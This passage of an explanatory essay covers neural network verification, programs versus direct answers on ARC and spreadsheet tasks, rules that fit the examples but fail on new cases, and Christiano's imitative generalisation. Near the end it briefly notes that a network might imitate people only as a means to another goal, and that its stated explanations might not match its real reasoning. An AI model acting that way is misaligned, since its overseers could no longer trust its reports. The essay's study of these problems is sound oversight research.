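| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't alter its label |
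| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels don't alter the label |

Transformers, the type of network used in language models, have only two or three layers in the competition, because full-sized ones are too hard to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's contest, in which VGGNet-16 was already the largest network. VGGNet-16 is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3. Progress was faster in other ways, as the number of ranked tools rose from seven to 13 and a new format allowed people to state properties that involve more than one network. Two researchers took two months to build the tool that came second in 2026, with help from Anthropic's Claude Code. Still, Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification "an open problem".

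It is especially clear with images how hard it is to write a specification. Nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, so researchers usually prove that a network's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. If the original answer was wrong, the proof only guarantees that it stays wrong. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether a robot's vision network gives the same answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Knowing this is useful, but it falls far short of showing that the robot is safe.

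The tools can also have bugs. The organisers give 10 points for a correct result and take away 150 for an incorrect one. If a tool reports a counterexample, they can check it by running the network on that input. They have no equally simple check when a tool reports that a property always holds, so researchers have created problems to catch tools that report false results.

Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained to give the same answer despite small changes in every pixel. One network, trained for changes of up to about 0.8% of the brightness range, classified 84% of test images correctly, and a tool could prove that 66% of the images would keep their correct label. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to about 3%, classified only 57% correctly, and the tool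 could prove that 35% of the images would keep their correct label. The tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each image but still ran out of time on about 5% of the 60,000 problems across all the networks. People who choose an opaque system for its accuracy may therefore have to give up some of that accuracy to get proofs.

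## What is lost when a program is demanded, and what the search costs

Getting proofs about a neural network can reduce accuracy, and so can requiring a system to answer with a program. To measure the second loss, researchers have to compare two systems that differ only in whether they return a program or a direct prediction, since otherwise one might do better because of a larger network or better training. Three studies come close to this. Programs did clearly better in 2017, the two methods were roughly level in 2024, and direct prediction did much better in 2026.

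### Spreadsheets, where programs did better

Microsoft Excel has a feature called FlashFill. The user types the right output for a few rows and Excel fills in the rest. If the first rows turn January into jan, February into feb and March into mar, then April should become apr. Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017), in *RobustFill*, trained two almost identical neural networks to do this job. One wrote a program in a DSL for editing text, which in this example would take the first three characters and put them in lower case. The other wrote the output directly, one character at a time. (Confusingly, Devlin and colleagues call this second method "program induction", while ARC researchers use "induction" for the first.)

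The test used 205 tasks from real spreadsheets. Each network was given four worked rows and had to get six more exactly right. When the program writer could produce only one program per task, the two methods scored about the same. When it could produce 100, and a computer picked one that fit the worked rows, it solved 81% of the tasks, against 53% for the direct predictor. Extra attempts didn't help the direct predictor, because there was no way to tell which one was right. Nearly all of the program writer's advantage therefore came from testing programs against the worked rows.

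The size of the programs' advantage depended on the scoring. Programs usually got all six rows right or none, whereas the direct predictor got some right and some wrong in 33% of tasks. When the researchers counted single rows instead of whole tasks, the programs' lead shrank to ten percentage points. The whole-task score matters more to someone who fills a whole column at once and needs every row to be right than to someone who accepts suggestions one cell at a time and can tolerate a few mistakes.

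These tasks suited programs because people had already designed a DSL that covered most of them. But about a fifth of the tasks needed one particular function for extracting part of a text, and no amount of search would have solved those tasks if the DSL had lacked it.

Requiring a program to fit every example exactly can also make the search fail if the examples contain mistakes. Excel's hand-built FlashFill solved 92% of the tasks without errors, but almost none once the researchers put one or two typing errors into the examples. The neural program writer lost only about two percentage points per error, because in this test it chose the program whose outputs came closest to the examples.

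### Puzzles that suit one method or the other

ARC puzzles involve a much wider range of rules than spreadsheets do. To get enough training data, Li and colleagues wrote 100 Python programs by hand, each of which solves one puzzle and can generate new grids for it. Language models then varied and combined these programs to make 100,000 new puzzles. The researchers trained both copies of Llama on the same puzzles and tested them on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The copies solved similar numbers of puzzles, but each failed on most of the puzzles the other solved.

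Some puzzles were easier for one method than for the other, at least with this network and this training data. Networks that start training from different random numbers solve somewhat different puzzles, so the researchers trained many copies of each kind to check whether the difference was due to chance. Copies that used the same method tended to solve the same puzzles, but there was no such correlation between program writers and direct predictors. Li and colleagues point out that in theory the difference should disappear with unlimited training data.

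To find out which kinds of puzzle suited each method, the researchers used ConceptARC, an older collection that sorts puzzles by the idea they test. Programs did better at counting, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. A program needs an exact definition of "more horizontal", and a simple definition can fail on a ragged shape. Programs were also good at combining several ideas, but this didn't help them on ConceptARC, where each puzzle tests only one.

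Program writing was more sensitive than direct prediction to the quality of the training puzzles. When GPT-4 wrote the puzzle descriptions instead of a smaller model, the program writer's score rose from 11% to 19%, while the direct predictor's rose only from 13.5% to 15%. Part of the score lost by demanding programs may therefore be due to poor training data rather than the demand itself.

The researchers then trained on about 400,000 puzzles and gave the direct predictor two aids. In test-time training, the network trains a little more on each puzzle's worked pairs before answering it. In reranking, it chooses the answer that looks most likely across several altered versions of the puzzle.

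| Method | Share of the 400 puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Programs, 20,000 per puzzle | 38% |
| Direct prediction without aids | 29% |
| Direct prediction with both aids | 43% |
| Programs and direct prediction combined | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

Which method performed better depended on the aids. This comparison is also less even than the first, because the direct predictor got 100,000 training puzzles that the program writer did not.

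The combined score gives a rough idea of what each method contributes. Programs solved 152 of the 400 puzzles, direct prediction solved 172, and the combination solved 227. If the combination solved only puzzles that at least one method could solve alone, then accepting only programs would have lost at least 75 of those solutions, and accepting only direct predictions would have lost at least 55. A team led by Ekin Akyürek also improved by combining methods, scoring 47.1% with its own direct predictor and 61.9% after adding both of the networks that Li and colleagues had released.

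The study contradicts the earlier result from spreadsheets, where direct prediction was simply worse. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider range of rules in ARC.

### How many programs a search needs

The program writer needed 20,000 programs per puzzle to reach 38%. This required too much computation for the official ARC competition, which limits the hardware entrants can use. For the competition, the team built a smaller version that wrote only a few hundred programs per puzzle and did no test-time training.

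| Smaller version | Public puzzles | Private competition puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 14% | 4% |
| Direct prediction | 32.25% | 18% |
| Combined | 36.5% | 19% |

The smaller search explains only part of the fall from 38% to 4%, because the private puzzles were also harder for both methods, as the direct predictor's scores show. On the public puzzles alone, the program writer fell from 38% to 14%, which is still a severe loss. The smaller search budget affected direct prediction much less, because that method doesn't depend on finding one good candidate among thousands.

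A short calculation shows why the number of programs matters so much. Suppose a network has a probability p of writing a fitting program on each try, and that the tries are independent. The probability that B tries produce at least one fitting program is

1 − (1 − p)^B.

If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1 in 2,000, then at least one of 384 tries succeeds about 17% of the time, and at least one of 20,000 almost always does. Harder puzzles have a smaller p, so they need proportionally more tries.

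In 2024 the cost of search looked like a serious obstacle. Greenblatt's search with GPT-4o had scored 42% with thousands of programs per puzzle. In their report on that year's competition, Chollet and colleagues estimated that the same approach would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 puzzles. They also argued that it no longer made sense to report a method's score without its computing budget, since any search can do better with more computing. It wasn't clear that language models helped much, because brute-force search through a DSL also reached about 40% on a comparable budget.

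The estimate was soon out of date. Two years later, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash write 16 programs for each of 120 harder tasks from ARC-AGI-2, and for between 102 and 106 of the tasks, at least one program fit the examples. Programs that fit had become easy to find, and the difficulty was now finding one that was also right.

### One model, with and without programs

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues wanted to know what it costs to demand a program from a model that could simply give the answer. They had the same model attempt the 120 public evaluation tasks in three ways:

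- To answer directly, the model predicted each output grid 12 times, and a vote among the predictions decided its two attempts.
- To answer with sampled programs, it wrote up to 16 programs for each task, independently of one another. A computer ranked them by how many worked pairs they reproduced. The top program supplied the first attempt, and the highest-ranked program that gave a different answer supplied the second.
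- To answer with evolved programs, it wrote one or two programs, and an evolutionary search then tested thousands of variants of them on the worked pairs. With a larger budget, the model could also suggest changes during the search.

A task counted as solved if a method got every test grid right in at least two of three runs. Direct answers solved 93 tasks and the best program method solved 68. Requiring a program therefore meant solving 25 fewer tasks, which lowered the score from 77% to 57%.

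Some tasks showed the opposite result. The table below pools the tasks that at least one program method solved. This makes programs look better than they would in practice, where nobody would know which method to trust on which task. The researchers first had the model write programs in their domain-specific language (DSL), then repeated the work in Python.

| Tasks solved by | Programs in the DSL | Programs in the DSL or ordinary Python |
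|---|---|---|
| Both direct answers and programs | 65 | 72 |
| Direct answers only | 28 | 21 |
| Programs only | 7 | 9 |
| Neither | 20 | 18 |

Once ordinary Python was allowed, programs solved seven of the 28 tasks that only direct answers had solved, although some of this gain may come from having more runs. No program method the researchers tried solved the other 21. Tasks that only direct answers solved tended to have larger grids, with a median of 456 cells compared with 316 for tasks that both approaches solved. They were also about twice as likely to have more than one test grid.

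When the program methods failed, they had usually still found a program that fit the examples. For 27 of the 28 tasks that only direct answers solved, at least one program reproduced every worked pair. Across all 120 tasks, 106 had a fitting program but at most 68 were solved, because a few examples usually fit several different rules.

This weakens the case for preferring programs because a computer can test them. When a program fit the examples, the final answer was correct on at most 64% of tasks, while direct answers, which nobody could test, were correct on 77% of all tasks. Someone who relied only on a program's fit with the examples would have made fewer mistakes by taking the untested grid. But people can also check a program by reading it or running it on new inputs, and the experiment didn't measure how much those checks would help.

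Li and colleagues found a much lower false-positive rate, about 9% of fitting programs, but it isn't directly comparable with these figures because it is a share of programs rather than tasks. An easy puzzle can add thousands of correct programs to the other 91%, while a hard puzzle may yield only a few fitting programs, all wrong. About half of the false positives they found belonged to puzzles where most fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would have removed them.

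Better selection would recover some of the lost tasks in the later study. The 16 sampled programs included a correct one for 71 or 72 tasks, but the ranking led to a correct answer on only 61 to 64. A classifier that the researchers trained to choose better gained about four tasks with independent samples, but made no measurable difference with evolved programs, which are often closely related. Even a perfect choice would have left programs about 20 tasks behind direct answers. More evolutionary search didn't help. When the researchers quadrupled the search limits in 188 cases that had reached them, no result changed.

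### What the same score costs

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues measured the resources each method used mainly by counting calls, or requests to the language model. They compared the methods at budgets that gave similar scores. The scores in this table give partial credit for tasks with several test grids, as ARC's leaderboard does, so they aren't comparable with the 93 and 68 above.

| Method | Calls per task | Score out of 120 |
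|---|---|---|
| One direct answer per test grid | 1.39 | 63.8 |
| Evolved programs | 5.16 | 64.7 |
| Sampled programs | 9.9 | 66.3 |

Programs thus took about four to seven times as many calls, but each call used about the same number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). When the researchers measured this on a newer model, an average call used 26,700 tokens for a grid and 29,300 for a program, most of them for internal reasoning in both cases.

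Once the model has written two programs, a computer can keep rearranging them and testing the variants without further calls to the model. This evolutionary search raised the average score from 49 to 58. When it started from a single program, it raised the score from 42 to 52, which is better than sampling a second program. Half of the searches from two programs took seven seconds or less, though the average was 100 seconds and the limit was 15 minutes. Asking the model for suggestions during the search brought no clear benefit. Without a starting program from the model, the same search found nothing.

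A system that writes programs can also stop searching early, because it can check whether a program fits the examples. ARC allows two attempts, so the researchers let each program method stop once it had two programs that fit the examples but gave different answers for the new grid. With a limit of 16 calls per task, sampling then used 38% fewer calls than the limit with no loss in score, and evolution used 49% fewer. Direct prediction can stop early only when several answers agree, which is a weaker signal.

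Stopping at the first fitting program would have saved 73% of the calls but solved about ten fewer tasks. A passed test is a useful signal for when to stop searching, but accepting the first program that passes is risky. The table already includes the savings from stopping early, so programs were still the more expensive way to reach a given score.

Without evolution, the model solved 2 to 12 more tasks in ordinary Python than in the DSL at every budget. The researchers think this is because it had seen far more Python in training. Evolution narrowed the gap, since the DSL's ready-made parts are easier to recombine. Restricting programs to a short list of permitted operations may therefore reduce the number of tasks solved, beyond any reduction from requiring a program in the first place.

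The team's work on quantum computers shows a similar drawback. A decoder is a program that uses noisy measurements from a quantum computer to work out which errors have occurred. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs with the help of language models, produced decoders in a domain-specific language (DSL) of 38 operations and in ordinary Python. Its best DSL decoder failed in 4.26% of trials and took 53 milliseconds per trial. Its best Python decoder failed in 1.95% but took 168 milliseconds, which is too slow for some uses. The team's own search within the DSL found a decoder that failed in 3.17% of trials and took 36 milliseconds. All of these decoders are programs, so the comparison shows the effect of restricting the language rather than the effect of requiring a program.

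### Whether the comparison was fair

In the ARC comparison, direct answers used an average of 16.7 model calls per task, while program methods could use at most 16. The model made 12 predictions for each test grid, or 24 calls for a task with two grids. The tasks that only direct answers solved often had more than one test grid, so the extra calls may account for some of the gap.

They can't account for all of it, because the gap was even wider when the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table gives average scores out of 120. A try is one prediction per test grid for direct answers and one sampled program per task for the others.

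| Tries | Direct answers | Python programs | DSL programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| 2 | 104.1 | 61.3 | 55.4 |
| 4 | 107.7 | 69.5 | 60.0 |
| 8 | 110.2 | 73.0 | 67.0 |

A single direct answer per grid beat eight programs by more than 20 tasks. A stronger model wrote better programs, but its direct answers improved even more, so the gap widened.

Memorization is harder to rule out. All 120 tasks are public, so either model may have been trained on them and their answers. In *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on that year's competition, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe giving a related model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or its colours. The model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. They take this as strong evidence that the model was trained on a lot of ARC data, though they can't tell how much that helped it.

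Some of the advantage of direct answers may come from memory, because a memorized grid would help a model that has to return a grid more than one that has to return a program. Testing on hidden tasks could show how much, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues used only public tasks.

It is also unclear how direct the direct answers were. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote an average of 21,800 tokens for each one, nearly all of them reasoning, although the largest possible grid has only 900 cells. The model may well have worked out a rule and tried it on the worked pairs before it produced the grid. The direct predictor that Li and colleagues trained could not do this, because it produced the grid straight away. The later experiment is therefore good evidence about what is lost when a system must hand over a rule that a computer can run, but much weaker evidence about whether a system does better by thinking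 in rules.

The program methods were also handicapped, because the model wrote its sampled programs without seeing how earlier ones had failed, and it made few suggestions during the evolutionary search. A human programmer usually runs a program, looks at what went wrong and rewrites it. A system that can debug its own programs this way might lose fewer tasks.

### Grids and programs in the leading systems

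ARC scores only the output grids, so a high score doesn't show whether a system used a program to produce them. The winners of the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 mostly didn't. According to Chollet and colleagues, the top entry scored 24% for $0.20 per task. It used test-time training, in which the network adapts to each task and then predicts the grid. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that the most successful entrants used DSLs mainly to produce more training puzzles. Chollet and colleagues regard test-time training as a kind of program search too, in which the network's weights come to represent a program for the task, but nobody can read such a program or audit its steps.

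Others at the time did search for explicit programs. Eric Pang evolved programs in Python, and Jeremy Berman evolved instructions in ordinary language. Commercial models did better than the competition entries, but at a higher price. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that the best of them scored 37.6%, at $2.20 per task. Software from the company Poetiq had Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task.

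Scores rose quickly in 2026. IntuitionLabs lists 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March, and over 95% for two systems that other companies had built around existing models. In November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize figures that put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%. With scores this high, a user who wants only the right grid has little reason to ask for a program, but the score doesn't measure whether the model found a rule in its reasoning.

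Some tests let a model write down what it learns as it goes. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier version of the model scored 62.7% in a set-up that let it carry forward whatever notes it chose. Such notes could state rules that people can read, but a computer can run them only if they are written as code.

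Results in the prize competition also improved greatly in 2026. Entrants had to work offline on limited hardware, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) had set the threshold for the main prize at 85% on hidden tasks. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed that threshold and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. Faisal credits the year's progress to both symbolic reasoning and adaptation to each task, which leaves open how much of the winning score came from programs.

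Another leading system, described by Frieder (2026) in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, clearly did use programs. It has several agents, and each writes programs for a task and tests them in its own workspace. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available language model and four graphics processors. This is far above the 57% that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues got from programs, although the tasks and models were different. The gap suggests that much of the loss they measured came from how their model had to write its programs, and that better methods can avoid it.

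But the score doesn't measure the programs alone. After the agents finish, another component inspects their solutions and revises the candidate grids. This step may correct the output of a program that fits the examples but fails on the new input. The submitted grid may therefore differ from every program's output, and then a person who had read and tested the program would not have checked the answer.

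## Why a rule that fits the examples may still be wrong

Program search often finds several programs that fit the examples but disagree about the new input. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which explanation is right.

### Three programs, three answers

Suppose a puzzle has these two worked pairs and this new input:

```
Pair 1                Pair 2                New input
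3 0 0      0 0 3      5 5 0      0 5 5      2 0 0
3 3 0  ->  0 3 3      5 0 0  ->  0 0 5      0 2 0
3 0 0      0 0 3      5 5 0      0 5 5      2 2 0
```

A program search might return these three programs:

```python
def mirror(g):
    return [row[::-1] for row in g]

def half_turn(g):
    return [row[::-1] for row in g[::-1]]

def sort_rows(g):
    return [sorted(row) for row in g]
```

The first program reverses every row. `half_turn` also reverses the order of the rows, which rotates the grid by 180 degrees, and `sort_rows` arranges the numbers in each row from lowest to highest. All three reproduce both worked outputs. In each pair the top and bottom rows are the same, so a half turn looks like a mirror image. The numbers in each row also never rise from left to right, so reversing a row happens to sort it. The new input has neither feature, and the programs give three different answers:

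```
mirror       half_turn    sort_rows
0 0 2        0 2 2        0 0 2
0 2 0        0 2 0        0 0 2
0 2 2        0 0 2        0 2 2
```

Running the programs can't show which answer is right. They agree on the worked pairs, which include the right outputs, but disagree on the new input, and the computer has no right output to compare those answers with.

For every possible answer to the new input, some program fits the examples and gives that answer. You can build one by adding a line to the top of any program that fits, so that it returns the grid you chose if the input is exactly the new grid. The line doesn't change the program's output on the examples, so the program still fits. Testing against the examples therefore can't rule out any answer to the new input, even though it rules out many programs.

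### Choosing between programs that fit

A preference for short rules removes programs with special exceptions like this, because each exception adds length. It also makes a lucky fit less likely, because there are fewer short rules than long ones. Suppose there are N candidate rules, each wrong on at least a share ε of inputs, and the examples are a random sample. The expected number of these rules that fit m examples by luck is at most

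N × (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose each candidate rule is wrong half the time. With ten examples, about one of 1,000 short rules will fit by luck, compared with almost 1,000 of a million longer ones. With only three examples, as in a typical ARC puzzle, 125 of the 1,000 short rules would fit. These figures depend on the number of candidates, not their length, so any equally small set of rules chosen before seeing the examples would protect against lucky fits just as well.

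Length also depends on the programming language. In Python, the expression in `mirror` is two characters shorter than the one in `sort_rows`, but that is little reason to trust `mirror`. In a DSL with ready-made operations for mirroring and rotating, `mirror` and `half_turn` would be equally short.

A majority vote among the fitting programs works if the wrong ones tend to give different answers. But suppose the search also finds a program that slides the coloured cells to the right-hand edge. It gives the same answer as `sort_rows` here, so that answer gets two votes and the others get one each. The vote therefore partly measures how many ways the search found to express similar ideas.

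More examples help if the candidate programs give different outputs for them. Another grid with matching top and bottom rows wouldn't distinguish `mirror` from `half_turn`. The right output for the new input above would eliminate at least two of the three programs. People often can't ask for such an example, and even puzzle designers can overlook the need for one. Mondorf and colleagues generated their puzzles from programs, so they knew the rule behind each one. When they reviewed the puzzles by hand, they still had to correct 6.2% of them because the rules were inconsistent or the examples left the rule ambiguous.

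People can also judge which rule is more plausible. Most would probably reject sorting by colour code, since the codes are arbitrary. ARC relies on this kind of judgement. Chollet designed it around basic concepts such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and solvers should prefer a simple combination of these to a complicated one. As a result, the rule that people find natural is usually the right one in ARC. Diseases aren't designed to fit human intuition, so a rule about patients can seem natural and still be false.

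### Long formulas and new cases

In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) tested whether shorter rules do better on new cases. Each problem presents several small worlds of about 5 to 12 objects. An object may have the property P, the property Q, both or neither, and two kinds of arrow, R and S, lead from one object to another. Some objects are labelled as belonging to an unknown concept. A language model has to write one logical formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world, and a computer checks the formula.

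In one problem, Batzoglou had produced the labels with this formula:

∀y ( S(x, y) → ∃z ( S(y, z) ∧ Q(z) ) )

An object x belongs to the concept if every object its S arrows lead to has an S arrow to something with property Q. As a formula in the models' notation, this rule has 15 parts. GPT-5.4 found exactly this formula, but GPT-5.2 wrote one with 70 parts that also fit every world. On a harder problem, GPT-5.2 wrote a fitting formula with 370 parts when 15 would have been enough. It treated different worlds as separate cases instead of stating a general rule.

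Batzoglou then created new worlds and labelled them with the original formulas. The table shows how often a formula that fit the examples picked out exactly the right objects in a new world. "Short" formulas are at most one part longer than the original formula.

| Model | Standard task, short | Standard task, longer | Contrast task, short | Contrast task, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97.6% | 41.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
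| GPT-5.4 | 92.6% | 24.8% | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 15.9% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 84.6% | 73.3% | 10.4% | 5.6% |

On the standard task, short formulas did much better than long ones. Part of the gap is automatic, because the short group includes exact copies of the original formulas, which are always right. Harder problems might also lead to both longer formulas and more failures. To address both concerns, Batzoglou excluded the exact copies and compared different models' formulas for the same problem. Compact formulas were right in 86.9% of new worlds and bloated ones in 12.5%.

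In the contrast task, a formula had to match the labels in about eight worlds and fail to match them in about two others. Even the short formulas that passed were usually wrong about new worlds. In one problem, the original formula had 18 parts, and two models each found a formula with eight. Their formulas differed from each other and from the original, yet all three passed. Batzoglou explains that the worlds for this task were built in a way that made them easier to satisfy with simple formulas. On the standard task, each new world had to rule out at least one remaining competing formula from a pool of about 1,500. A short rule therefore deserves more trust when the examples have already ruled out competing short rules.

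Longer formulas are both harder to read and more likely to fail, so readability and correctness go together to some extent. Someone who rejected the 370-part formula as unreadable would probably have avoided a wrong rule. But a readable rule can easily be wrong. `sort_rows` is as clear as `mirror`, and the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia fits on one line. Batzoglou also took the original formulas from a library of fairly short templates, so a preference for short formulas was bound to suit them. In a subject as complicated as the sceptics expect human knowledge to be, the short rule may be wrong.

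### Letting people judge which rule is plausible

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using human judgement to choose between hypotheses that fit the data, an approach called imitative generalisation. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical account of the idea, explains that Christiano worried about the assumptions neural networks rely on when the data leave a question open. A network may learn an explanation that no person would consider sensible, and its mistakes may appear only when circumstances change.

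Suppose D is a set of examples with known labels, and people want labels for a different set, D′. A computer searches for a hypothesis z, written in a form that people can understand, that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum covers every example x in D and its correct label y. Prior(z) is how probable people think z is before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that people give to the correct label if they assume z is true. People couldn't rate every hypothesis against every example, so neural networks would learn to imitate their ratings.

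Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, illustrated it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photos is standing on snow, but some in the unlabelled photos are on grass. One hypothesis is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is that a photo shows a husky if the lower half of the image is mostly white. Both fit the labelled photos, and a network could easily learn the second.

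Suppose there are 100 labelled photos, and people using either hypothesis give each correct label a probability of 0.9. They think the first hypothesis has a 1 in 100 chance of being true and the second a 1 in a million chance. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| | Looks like a wolf | White lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, log Prior(z) | −4.6 | −13.8 |
| Fit to the 100 photos | −10.5 | −10.5 |
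| Total | −15.1 | −24.4 |

People choose the wolf description because they find it more plausible. They use it to label a random sample of the new photos, including some of huskies on grass. A network learns to imitate these labels and labels the remaining photos. It only has to extend the labels from a random sample to the rest of the same set, because people have already handled the change from snow to grass.

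The more plausible hypothesis doesn't always score higher, though. The white-pixel rule may be easier to apply than a description of a dog. If people using it gave each correct label a probability of 0.99, its total would be about −14.8, and it would beat the wolf description even though people considered it 10,000 times less likely. More photos of huskies on snow would increase its lead. Human judgement can decide between hypotheses that fit about equally well, but enough misleading data can outweigh it.

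### Why this is hard to do

If z describes dog breeds, it might fill a few pages, but for harder subjects it could be as large as a library. People might still be able to use it, since they would need only the passages relevant to one question. Judging it is much harder, because they have to estimate how likely it is that all of z is true, and they can think about only a few statements at a time. If z contained 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be about 1 in 23,000.

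Real statements depend on one another, and checking them in small groups may not reveal how. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives an example with a four-sided die. Consider the statements "the result is 1 or 2", "the result is 1 or 3" and "the result is 1 or 4". Any two of them are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last statement is changed to "the result is 2 or 3", any two are still true together a quarter of the time, so a person who checked every pair would notice no difference, but all three are never true together.

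People using z may also predict less accurately than a network that learned directly from D, because it is hard to describe a breed in words well enough for someone to recognise it. One alternative is to make z a neural network with written labels on its parts, so that people don't have to put everything into words. But someone could wrongly label a snow detector "husky detector", and it would fit the photos just as well. To catch the mistake, people would have to notice that fur and ears had no effect on it.

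Christiano later came to think that z would need to reflect the structure of an ordinary trained network, which brings back the problem of understanding such a network. Barnes said they had no version in mind that seemed likely to work, although the direction seemed right. Even if they found a version that worked, a network might imitate people's answers only as a means to some other goal, and stop when imitation no longer served that goal.

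Training a system to explain each prediction and penalising explanations that people find suspicious would be easier, but the explanations, like a chain of thought, might not match the system's real reasoning. A network could rely on snow and still output that the dog resembles a wolf. Imitative generalisation avoids this particular problem because people have to use z to make predictions, so a z that omits important information will score badly.

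### Right answers with unintended rules

The stated rules that Beger and colleagues studied were explanations of this easier kind. Their 480 puzzles came from ConceptARC, whose designers had written down the intended rule for each puzzle. The researchers sorted the stated rules into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that were unintended but still worked on every example, and those that failed on the examples. Four of the researchers independently classified the same 192 rules to check how much the results depended on who did the sorting. On average, two people agreed about 85% of the time.

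The table covers correct grids only. The models received the grids as numbers and could run Python code.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The solution to one puzzle depended on which shape lay at the bottom of an overlapping stack. Claude Sonnet 4 instead wrote a rule that looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. The rule worked on the examples and would have worked on all the puzzle's test grids, but it would fail on a similar puzzle where the bottom shape filled more of its rectangle. More test grids of the same kind would not have exposed the difference, but a person could see it by reading the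 rule.

Unintended rules were also common when the answer was wrong. For 52% of o3's incorrect grids, the rule given in ordinary language was a false positive, meaning that it worked on every example but was not the intended rule. The figure was 25% for Gemini and 21% for Claude.

The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because people saw coloured pictures and so couldn't be misled by the numbers that encode the colours. The researchers don't regard unintended rules as incorrect, since the examples support them. A model's stated rule may also change from one attempt to the next. When the researchers ran 48 test cases three times, each model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases.

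When the models worked from pictures, their rules were often better than their grids. The best model, o3, stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but got only 29% of the grids right, often because it misread the picture. A person could have read the rule and applied it correctly.

### Working backwards from a wrong answer

Researchers can also look for a rule when nobody has stated one. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to find programs that explain people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. They excluded blank grids, copied grids and likely mouse slips, which left 6,261 different wrong grids. They gave a language model each wrong grid and a correct program for the puzzle. The model suggested small sets of changes to the program, and a computer kept any version that reproduced the wrong grid, allowing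 up to two mismatched cells in larger grids.

This worked for about 49% of people's wrong attempts and 51% to 63% of the wrong attempts by two AI models, one tested at three levels of reasoning effort. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the odd one out, which turns red. The most common wrong answer matched a program that turned the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

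Most of these errors would have failed a test against the examples. Only 1.7% of the human errors that the method could reproduce matched a program that fit every example, and another 21% matched one that fit some of them. For Qwen3.5-27B, the more accurate of the two AI models, the shares were 6.7% and 40%. These figures are far below the 52% that Beger and colleagues found for o3, but the puzzles, models and methods were different. A search that makes small changes to the correct program is unlikely to find a rule based on a different idea, such as the order of the colour codes.

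The programs behind human errors also tended to be too simple. On half of the puzzles, they were 19% shorter than the correct program on average. The method favours shorter programs, but when the researchers applied it to correct answers, the programs were only 5% shorter. This doesn't contradict Batzoglou's finding that shorter formulas do better, because he compared only formulas that fit all the examples, while someone who hasn't checked every example may settle on a short rule that doesn't fit them all.

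A program that reproduces a wrong answer shows that a simple rule could have produced it. As LeGris and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the person used that rule, or how they arrived at it. Often more than one program reproduced the same wrong grid. The researchers tested their method on 148 wrong grids they had made with known faulty programs. When they allowed up to three changes, it found a program for all but one of the grids. But it recovered the exact program only 62% to 65% of the time, depending on the limit they set on changes. To find out which rule a person or model was following, researchers would need that person's or model's answer to another grid on which the candidate programs give different results.

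## Whether people find faults by reading rules

When several programs fit the same examples, a person may be able to reject a wrong one, such as `sort_rows`, by reading it. The safety case for readable rules depends on people noticing such faults, but experiments with readers have measured three different abilities:

- *Predicting what a rule will do.* Someone sees `sort_rows` and a new grid, and works out which grid the program will return.
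- *Learning from a rule.* Someone studies a rule and then does the task better without help.
- *Catching errors.* Someone notices that a rule, or one of its answers, is wrong.

Only catching errors directly improves safety. A person who predicts the output of `sort_rows` perfectly will still get the puzzle wrong, because the program is wrong. Predicting the output helps indirectly, since it is hard to judge a rule without knowing what it does.

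### Chess rules that experts could not follow

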